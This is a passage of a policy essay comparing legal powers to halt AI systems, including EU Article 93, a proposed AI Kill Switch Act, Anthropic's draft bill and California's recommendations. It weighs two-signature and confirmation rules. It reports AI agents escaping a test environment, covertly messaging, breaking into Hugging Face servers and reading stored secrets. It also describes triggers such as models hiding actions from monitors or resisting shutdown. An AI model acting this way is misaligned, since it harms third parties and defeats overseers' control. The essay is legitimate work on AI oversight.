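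An official who needs no second signature can still bargain, because the company needs his signature to get its product back. Anthropic's promises concerned the models themselves, so they were more like a condition on a loan than a demand for something unrelated. Because the terms were vague and the talks were private, outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up.

The power also affects companies that have never received a letter. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that process. A developer may therefore delay a release without a halt order, and Congress and the courts would have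 no order to review.

### The European Commission's power

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act is more explicit. Under it, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to restrict its supply in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026. Article 93 calls this a "request", but a company that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

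Several other bodies can speak before the Commission acts, but none of them can stop it:

- A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission's AI Office to a model that may pose a concrete risk across the EU.
- The AI Office can evaluate the model, but it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has one representative from each member state.
- National regulators can ask the Commission to use its powers. They cannot use Article 93 themselves.
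- The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers adequate commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The duty to consult the member states applies to the evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the article does not repeat that condition for withdrawing a model. On the wording alone, the Commission could order a withdrawal without an evaluation, and so without consulting the member states. Skipping the evaluation would be unwise except in an emergency, because it would be the Commission's best evidence in court.

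The Commission has 27 members and ordinarily decides by majority, unless it has delegated a decision. Those members all belong to one institution, as do the five votes on the Federal Reserve Board, so their agreement does not make a two-signature rule. The member states have a separate role, but it is only advisory.

The Commission normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond before taking a measure against it, but it can skip this step in urgent cases. The company can also sue in the EU's courts. A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend the measure, so the model stays off the European market unless a judge intervenes. The Commission's power is limited to that market, so a company that withdraws a dangerous model from Europe can keep training it in California.

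### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress has not passed a law that specifically lets an official halt an AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one proposal, H.R. 9917, on July 23. They did so after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text that Lieu posted, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. A system is covered only if the company also offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The Homeland Security Secretary would update these definitions annually. Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off users and shut it down.

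The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something that its developer or operator had not intended, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
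- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

Only one of these requires someone to have been harmed. If engineers discover that a model has hidden its ability to write malicious code from a monitoring program, the Secretary could act before the model attacks anything. But the incident must already have happened, so a convincing forecast that next month's version will deceive its monitors would not be enough.

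The incident must also occur outside structured testing. Anadolu Agency points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during an evaluation, so it would not necessarily have triggered the law it helped inspire. The June order is also a poor match for the bill, because officials feared that people would misuse Fable, whereas the bill is mostly about what a system does against its developer's wishes. A jailbroken model that helps a criminal find a software flaw may be doing what its user asked.

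H.R. 9917 amends only the Homeland Security Act, so it would leave the Commerce Department's export powers in place. Two cabinet secretaries could then each restrict the same model on different grounds. This is the reverse of a two-signature rule, because one secretary could act even if the other refused.

The bill favors graduated measures. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary would have to consider whether to require that companies can slow a system down, limit its computing power, disable one capability or move its users to an earlier version. An emergency order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. If a model used by hospitals and banks altered its own safety rules in one banking product, cutting off that product might be proportionate where shutting down the whole model would not be.

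Before determining that an incident has occurred, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. He can still sign the halt order even if one of them objects that the evidence is thin. The bill makes no exception for an official who cannot be reached, so a company might later argue that no consultation took place, though a court would probably accept a serious attempt in an emergency.

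The Secretary must also act "through" the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. This is not a second signature either, because the agency is part of his department and its director works for him.

The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and notify affected users where it could. After notice and a hearing, defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. For a company that just met the $500 million revenue threshold, that is almost fifteen times its daily revenue from the technology.

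To appeal, the company would first ask the official who gave the order to reconsider. It would have 48 hours from the signing to do so. The official would then have five days to decide, and failure to respond would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. Appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, but the bill does not require this court to expedite its review.

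The bill sets no end date for an order and does not require the Secretary to lift one when the danger has passed. He must report to Congress on the incident and the measures he ordered, but Congress does not have to approve them. The bill would share this feature with the June order, whose critics were troubled by it, though it would define triggers, which the June order did not.

### Anthropic's draft and the judge's approval

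Anthropic has proposed a rule much closer to the approval rule for Federal Reserve lending. Politico reported on October 16 that the company was showing members of Congress a draft bill, and Anthropic confirmed the report. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, but only a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could order one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

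Under Anthropic's draft, the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. H.R. 9917 has a lower damage threshold, but it mostly concerns what a system has already done. Anthropic's draft would allow a halt before anything had gone wrong if the predicted harm was severe enough.

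Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test the models periodically. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, and the department would then have to persuade a judge. By comparison, about a day passed in June between Jassy's warning and Lutnick's letter. The judge's approval need not take long if the evidence is ready, since federal judges can grant temporary orders within hours in other kinds of case.

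The developers could pay these evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result, though that may not be enough to make the evaluators independent. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. An evaluator who softens a finding could keep a case from reaching the judge.

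Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design. It lost its two newest models for 18 days under an order that needed one signature. Its draft bill would stop the Commerce Department from acting alone, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes. A high threshold for halts also protects the company. But Anthropic supported some halt power before the dispute. Days before the June letter arrived, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism.

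Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft law "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

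Unlike the Treasury Secretary, a federal district judge holds office for life unless Congress removes her. Anthropic's is the only American proposal that requires someone outside the President's control to agree before a federal halt begins.

### California's immediate order

California's recommendations also involve a judge, but after the halt rather than before it. Governor Gavin Newsom released them on November 18 in a report that a state agency prepared with advice from four outside experts. State officials could halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

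The power is meant for when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). If the legislature made refusal a strict condition, officials would have to ask the company first and give it time to answer. That step took the White House an afternoon in June. A law could shorten it by treating a failure to answer within, say, an hour as a refusal.

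Under California's proposal, a court can review a halt but does not have to confirm it. The state could act within minutes under either a review rule or a confirmation rule, but the two differ in whom a slow court disadvantages. If officials halted a model on Monday and no judge had ruled by Friday, a confirmation rule with a four-day limit would let the company switch the model back on. Under California's proposal, the halt would continue, and the company would have to persuade a court to end it.

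The California recommendations have two other features that H.R. 9917 lacks. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate each order and update its guidance. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would also let the state cap the use of AI to design more capable AI. The state could use that power to restrict development inside a company before the company had any product to withdraw.

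None of this is binding. Legislators return on December 7, and Newsom will soon hand over to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who would have to sign any bill. Congress could also override a state law. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, including some of California's. Those categories do not obviously include emergency shutdowns, so a state halt power might survive. California could then order an immediate halt to a model that the Commerce Department could not stop without a court's approval.

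### The Senate negotiations

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another federal bill. As of September, it would have let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe and let the company challenge the decision in federal court, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). That suggests a single authority with later court review, as in California. But the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have, and the reported terms did not identify the office that would use it. The terms also applied to releasing a model, so they would not necessarily cover one already in use.

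The table lists powers in force separately from proposals. Court review counts as a second party's agreement only if the halt cannot begin until the court approves it.

| Power | Who starts the halt | Who must agree, and when | If the second party is silent | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | | | | |
| Commerce Department export order | Commerce Secretary | No one | There is no second party, and the order stands until the department lifts it | Single authority |
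| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | No one, though the AI Office consults the member states' board before an evaluation | The Commission can still act | Consultation on the evaluation, single authority over the restriction |
| **Proposed** | | | | |
| H.R. 9917 | Homeland Security Secretary | No one, though he consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before the order | He can probably act once he has asked | Consultation |
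| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., before the halt | The model keeps running | Approval |
| California's recommendations | State officials | No one, though the company can go to court afterward | The halt continues | Single authority with later court review |
| Senate draft, as reported in September | The federal government, with no office named | Apparently no one, though the company can go to court | The block probably continues | Unsettled, but closest to single authority |

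## The case for and against a second signature on AI halts

Requiring a second signature before an AI halt begins is a poor way to prevent one official from misusing the power. The second official may answer to the same President, and a dangerous system would keep running until both had signed. A better rule would let one official halt a system at once but make the order lapse within days unless an independent office confirmed it. Even that rule would leave a dangerous system running if the only official who could start a halt didn't want to.

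Congress may have to decide soon, because Representative Ted Lieu wants it to pass his AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, before its term ends (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Klaassen and Frazier warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers want kill switches even though it remains unclear "who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off, and when it's justified." They cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

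### The argument in premises

The argument for making both officials sign first has five premises:

1. An overseer who can act alone may halt a system by mistake, out of rivalry or for political advantage.
2. A second signatory would stop such orders.
3. The two officials would judge independently.
4. The delay would be tolerable.
5. The second official would not bargain with their consent.

**Therefore:** a halt order should need both signatures before it takes effect.

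The argument for a second signature holds only if every premise is at least roughly true. If the two officials tend to make the same mistakes, for example, the second signature will stop few wrongful halts. If getting it takes too long, the harm from the delay will outweigh the benefit of stopping them.

### Error, rivalry and politics

The June order against Anthropic's models is good evidence that one official can halt a system on disputed grounds. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings behind the order and said the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". The institute also asked whether the government could now shut down an American lab whenever a vulnerability surfaced, regardless of who reported it. Every model has flaws that somebody can find, so a competitor could easily supply the report.

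The order may still have been justified. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, allows that it could have reflected either a legitimate cybersecurity concern or a disproportionate response. Either way, one signature was enough to impose it.

The Federal Reserve's record offers less support for this fear. Before 2010 the Board could lend without anyone else's consent, and no well-documented case shows it using Section 13(3) to reward a political friend. But halts are easier to abuse than loans. An emergency lending program must now be open to at least five borrowers, so the Board would struggle to design one for a single favored company. A halt order usually names one company, so the case for some outside check is stronger for halts.

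Some critics don't want the government to have the power to halt AI at all. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls a mandatory kill switch "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. The article also cites a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch, which its supporters abandoned partly because central control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure. The Washington Examiner column *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further. A second signature would address part of this worry, because stealing one official's credentials would not be enough to trigger a shutdown.

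Thierer also thinks the government is very unlikely to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. A second signature would make that problem worse, even though it would help with his other objection, so a legislator who wants to answer him has to decide which objection matters more.

### Whether a second official would refuse

The Federal Reserve's record contains no clear case of a Treasury Secretary stopping a mistake. Secretaries supported the emergency loans of 2008, 2020 and 2023, and Steven Mnuchin's refusal in November 2020 ended lending that few borrowers were using. If a Secretary privately discouraged a proposal, good or bad, the public record would not show it.

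If the law had also required Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to sign the June order, he would probably have done so within the hour, because he had taken part in that morning's meeting and was the administration's contact for Amazon's warning. A judge might have asked for evidence that the letter did not contain. How plausible the premise is therefore depends on who the second signatory is.

Even a judge would need a standard for reviewing a halt order. Krikorian, of the software organization Mozilla, argues in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that a shutdown power needs a threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the order and independent checks. A second signature supplies only the last of these. If the law permits a halt for any "unacceptable risk", the second official can question whether the first is sincere but can hardly say that the order breaks the law.

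Officials can also pressure a company into a halt without ordering one. The administration first asked Anthropic to pause its release, without success, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. A smaller company, or one with a large government contract, might have agreed. A two-signature rule would weaken this pressure, because the official could no longer be sure of carrying out the threat. But a company might still withdraw its product quietly to avoid a public dispute over whether it is dangerous.

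### Independent judgment

The two officials should not answer to the same boss or rely on the same information. A rule that paired the Commerce and Homeland Security Secretaries would copy Section 13(3)'s requirement for two approvals but not the Board's protection from dismissal, so the President could remove both signatories.

It is harder to keep the two signers from relying on the same information. In June the officials relied largely on one report from Amazon, and in 2020 Mnuchin approved lending programs that his staff had helped to design.

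Westover and Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue in an essay that Common Dreams describes that scientists and regulators do not know how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in future. They are criticizing case-by-case regulation as a whole, but if they are right, a second signature would also do less than its supporters hope. Two honest officials with no common boss could both trust the same inadequate test. If the test erred, they would both halt a safe system or both leave a dangerous one running.

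One partial remedy is to give the second official an independent source of information. In legislative proposals published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". A judge who could question such an evaluator would not depend on the Commerce Department's summary. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them. He said the only bill the company had promoted would mostly limit the government's blocking power to cases of imminent catastrophic harm.

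### When consent is missing

Refusing the second signature has different consequences for Federal Reserve lending and AI halts. If the Treasury Secretary withholds consent, the Federal Reserve makes no emergency loan. Sound companies may fail in a panic as a result, but the refusal puts no public money at risk and the central bank can still use its ordinary tools. If the second official withholds consent to a halt, the AI system suspected of causing the danger keeps running. A rule that restrains a risky act by the government would therefore protect a possibly risky act by a company when applied to halts. A law as cautious as the lending rule would instead require two signatures to keep a suspect system running.

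The tolerable delay therefore depends on how fast the harm grows. In the best-documented cases of 2020 and 2023, the Treasury took no more than a day or two to approve emergency lending, but both it and the Federal Reserve wanted to lend. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of what an AI system can do in that time.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. It was running many agents at once, each a copy of a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs. The timeline combines dates from four accounts: Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*; CyberScoop; Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*; and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

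| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents gained indirect access to the internet for the first time |
| July 4 | Their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials and repaired the flaw they had used |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents found a new way to exchange messages |
| July 9, 02:28 UTC | Agents took the first recovered action in the campaign against Hugging Face |
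| July 11 | Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its users |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by AI agents |
| July 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |

Dubach counts 17,613 actions in the campaign, an average of about 3,500 a day. According to Willison, the agents went from a foothold in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

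A second signature would have made no difference to the first eleven days of this campaign, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking anyone and Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) argues for a government shutdown power on the grounds that the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. The problem was detection, and nobody could have addressed a halt order to OpenAI during those four days, whether it needed one signature or two.

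The delay from a second signature matters more when someone notices the problem early. Suppose an alarm had reached a government official when the agents gained their foothold, and he had signed a halt order an hour later. If a second official had needed another twelve hours to read the file and agree, the agents could have finished taking over the servers before the order took effect. Twelve hours adds little to the response time when discovery takes eleven days, but it is most of the response time when discovery takes minutes. OpenAI said in its August report that it now had faster ways to detect and stop unsafe activity. If that is true across the industry, waiting for signatures will make up a larger share of the delay than it did in July.

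Companies may also automate the fastest part of a halt. OpenAI is aiming for shutdown procedures that need no human, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), which also describes a Salesforce product that cuts agents off from resources they need. If such tools work, a government order will matter less in the first minutes and more when a company refuses to act or wants to restart too soon. Those disputes can last hours or days, as the calls between the White House and Anthropic did in June, so the delay from a second review would do less harm. It would still be reckless to design the law assuming that every company's automatic shutdown will work.

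The incident also bears on who should agree to end a halt. After the outage on July 4, OpenAI made repairs and resumed evaluations within three days. The agents found a new way to communicate the next day and began the campaign the day after that. A second reviewer might also have missed the problem, but they would have had time to look for it while no attack was under way.

### Bargaining over consent

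There is no proven case of a Treasury Secretary trading approval of Federal Reserve emergency lending for something unrelated, but this is weak reassurance because such a trade would happen in private.

Bargaining over a halt would involve the AI company as well as the two officials. A finance company that needs an emergency loan has to persuade both the Board and the Secretary to act, whereas an AI company that wants to avoid a halt has to persuade only one of two officials to do nothing, which is an easy favor to grant. The second official could ask for more study, miss a call or raise a question about the evidence. The company might offer that official a data center in the official's home state, or remind the White House of its support.

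An official who wants a halt may have to bargain for the second signature. If the Homeland Security Secretary needs the Commerce Secretary's signature while AI agents are attacking a power company, the Commerce Secretary could ask in return to take over a program that both departments want. The Commerce Secretary's bargaining position would get stronger as the damage grew.

A deadline and published reasons would limit this bargaining, as they would in lending. So would choosing a second official with little to trade. A judge cannot lawfully discuss the case privately with the company and has no budget or rival program to protect. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a judge will not bargain, but the same assumption about a cabinet officer depends mostly on the officer's good character.

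### Choosing the second signatory

| Second signatory | Speed | Expertise | Exposure to pressure | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet officer | Hours, if available and willing | Depends on the department's staff | High, because the President can dismiss them | To the President and Congress, and indirectly to voters |
| Federal judge | Hours for a temporary order, longer for a full hearing | Usually little technical knowledge | Low, because judges serve for life | To higher courts, through written reasons |
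| Independent board | Hours with members on call, days if the full board must meet | Potentially the highest, with its own engineers | Depends on protection from dismissal | To Congress, through reports and hearings |

A cabinet officer has the strongest democratic claim to the second signature. Halting a model that hospitals and banks use is a political decision as well as a technical one, and someone voters can indirectly punish should be responsible for it. The same argument supports the Treasury Secretary's role in emergency lending. But in lending, the elected government's signature balances that of a partly independent Board. If a cabinet officer has already ordered the halt, a second cabinet officer adds more of the accountability to voters that the decision already has.

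A judge would be an independent second signer. A federal judge has found that the government's action against one AI company was likely unlawful retaliation, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a precedent for asking judges to confirm emergency orders. Under the Act, the Attorney General can authorize urgent surveillance immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days, and the surveillance must stop if the court refuses.

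That court also shows the weakness of using a judge, because it has historically approved the great majority of applications. Its defenders credit the government's careful preparation, while critics blame the fact that the judge usually hears only one side. A judge deciding whether an AI model has escaped its developer's control would likewise depend on whoever explained the evidence. The developer should be able to respond, at least by telephone, and the court should have technical advisers who work for neither side.

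An independent board of engineers and lawyers would need less explained to it than a judge would. It could keep three members on call at all times and test the government's claims itself. In the United States, though, the President could probably dismiss its members at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*. A country whose constitution allows it to protect board members from dismissal might reasonably prefer a board to a judge. For the United States, a judge on call, with engineers advising the court, seems better.

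### Three rules, three cases

The choice of signatory matters under any rule, but the rules also fail in different ways. Under prior approval, both officials must sign before a halt begins. Under 72-hour confirmation, one official can halt a system, but the order lapses unless the second confirms it within three days. Under joint lifting, one official can halt a system, but both must agree to restart it.

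| Rule | Who gains if the second official stays silent | How long a wrongful halt lasts | How a missed halt arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The company, because its system keeps running | It never starts if the second official withholds consent | The second official refuses, delays or is out of reach |
| 72-hour confirmation | The official who ordered the halt for three days, then the company | Three days, if the second official does not confirm | The order lapses while the danger continues |
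| Joint lifting | Whoever wants the halt to continue | Indefinitely, if either official refuses to lift it | The first official never orders a halt, or both lift it too early |

Legislators decide what happens when an agency doesn't respond, sometimes without much attention. A bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in November would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. That protects companies from an agency that never answers, but an agency could also use the rule to help a favored company by delaying its review.

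**A real danger when the second official is unreachable.** Suppose a company's agents are breaking into a hospital network at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the company refuses to stop them, and the second official is out of contact until noon on Sunday. Requiring prior approval would let the agents continue for 42 hours, more than three times as long as the July agents needed to take over their groups of servers. Either of the other rules would allow the halt to begin on Friday evening.

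If the second official cannot be reached until Tuesday, the confirmation rule also fails, because the unconfirmed order lapses at six on Monday evening and the agents may resume. A rule requiring both officials to lift a halt keeps the system off, but it would do so even if the company had fixed everything by Saturday. A list of deputies who could sign instead would help under all three rules. Section 13(3) provides no such list for the Treasury Secretary.

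**A halt aimed at a political opponent's company.** An official halts a model on thin evidence because the company's founder funds the opposition's campaigns. If the second official is independent, prior approval works best because the halt never begins. Under confirmation, it can last until Monday evening. Joint lifting works worst, because the hostile official can block the restart by declining to sign, and the company has to hope a court will intervene.

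The June order lasted 18 days with no second official involved. Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government had its own incentive to settle quickly, since a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A smaller company could not count on the government having that incentive. If the second official is loyal to the same President, all three rules let the halt continue for as long as the President wants.

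**A danger at a company the administration favors.** This case is plausible. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, and the board reinstated him eleven days later after President Trump lobbied it directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That episode concerned a chipmaker's leadership, not an AI halt, but it is evidence that a President may intervene personally for a company he values.

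Suppose evaluators find that a favored company's model has started hiding its actions from its monitors, and the President tells the Homeland Security Secretary not to halt it. None of the three rules helps, because all three depend on the Secretary to order the halt. If she defies him and orders it, a second official loyal to the President can still stop it. Under prior approval, that official can refuse to sign, and under confirmation, he can let the order lapse after three days. Under joint lifting, the halt lasts until the President replaces the Secretary with someone willing to sign the restart.

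Section 13(3) has the same gap, because only the Board can start a program. The remedy for AI halts is to let an independent evaluator who has found an imminent danger ask a judge directly for a temporary halt if the government has not acted within a day. Letting more people trigger halts would produce some additional wrongful ones, so the judge would need to require strong evidence.

Of the three rules, confirmation has the most tolerable failures. Its worst wrongful halt is short if the second official is honest, and its worst missed halt comes after people have had three days to prepare. Joint lifting is still useful after an independent office has confirmed the danger, because the risk of a political halt is then lower and restarting too early, as OpenAI did on July 7, becomes the more serious worry.

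### Objections to provisional halts

**The official could keep renewing the order.** Ten 72-hour orders in a row would keep a system off for a month. A law could allow only one provisional order per danger and require the second official's consent before any further order. The official might then present the same facts as a new danger, and a judge would have to decide whether it was new. A cap on total days without confirmation would help if the judge was slow. Such limits matter more than whether the law calls an order "provisional". As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional halt of up to 45 days, which the same Secretary could follow with renewable orders of up to 90 days each. One official could therefore keep a system off for 135 days before having to renew an order.

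**A three-day halt can do serious damage.** A company that earns $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day, so a 72-hour halt would cost it about $300 million in sales, not counting customers who leave for good. An official could also time the order for the week of a product launch or a share sale. Some of the harm falls on the public. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that the June order hurt cyber defenders who were using Anthropic's models. The order gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply, according to adakonig's *The Wrong Lever*, so customers had little time to prepare.

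This is the best objection to confirmation, and the possible remedies would only reduce the damage. The law could require the official to choose the narrowest measure that would work, such as disabling one capability. It could also allow a three-day stop to a training run more readily than cutting off a hospital's software, because engineers can usually resume training from a saved copy and lose mostly time and computing power. Compensation for unconfirmed halts would help companies, but an official worried about the cost might hesitate over a real danger. For some systems, three days would still be too long, and a 24-hour limit with a judge on call would be better.

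**The second official will confirm almost anything.** This objection has some merit. By the time a judge reviews the halt, the system is already off, and confirming the order feels safer than risking blame for the next attack. A judge would be blamed far more for ending a halt an hour before a disaster than for prolonging an unnecessary one by two weeks, which would mostly annoy a company and its customers. Having the order lapse unless the judge confirms it helps a little, because prolonging the halt then requires action. Requiring written findings helps more, because a judge who finds no evidence of danger has to say so or fabricate some.

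**Officials may order halts too casually.** If someone else will review the order a few days later, the first official may sign it without reading much. Sagan described this kind of shirking. Publishing every provisional order, with its evidence and its outcome, would give the official a record to defend. It would also make it harder for an official whose recent orders had all lapsed to get a new one taken seriously, which might be a problem if the new danger was real.

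A halt order works on a company that runs the model on its own servers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough computers can run a copy, and adakonig points out that there is then no owner to call to switch it off. The same is true of an agent that has copied itself to other machines. No signature rule fixes this, but the problem makes the early hours more important, because a halt issued after the weights have left the company's servers may come too late.
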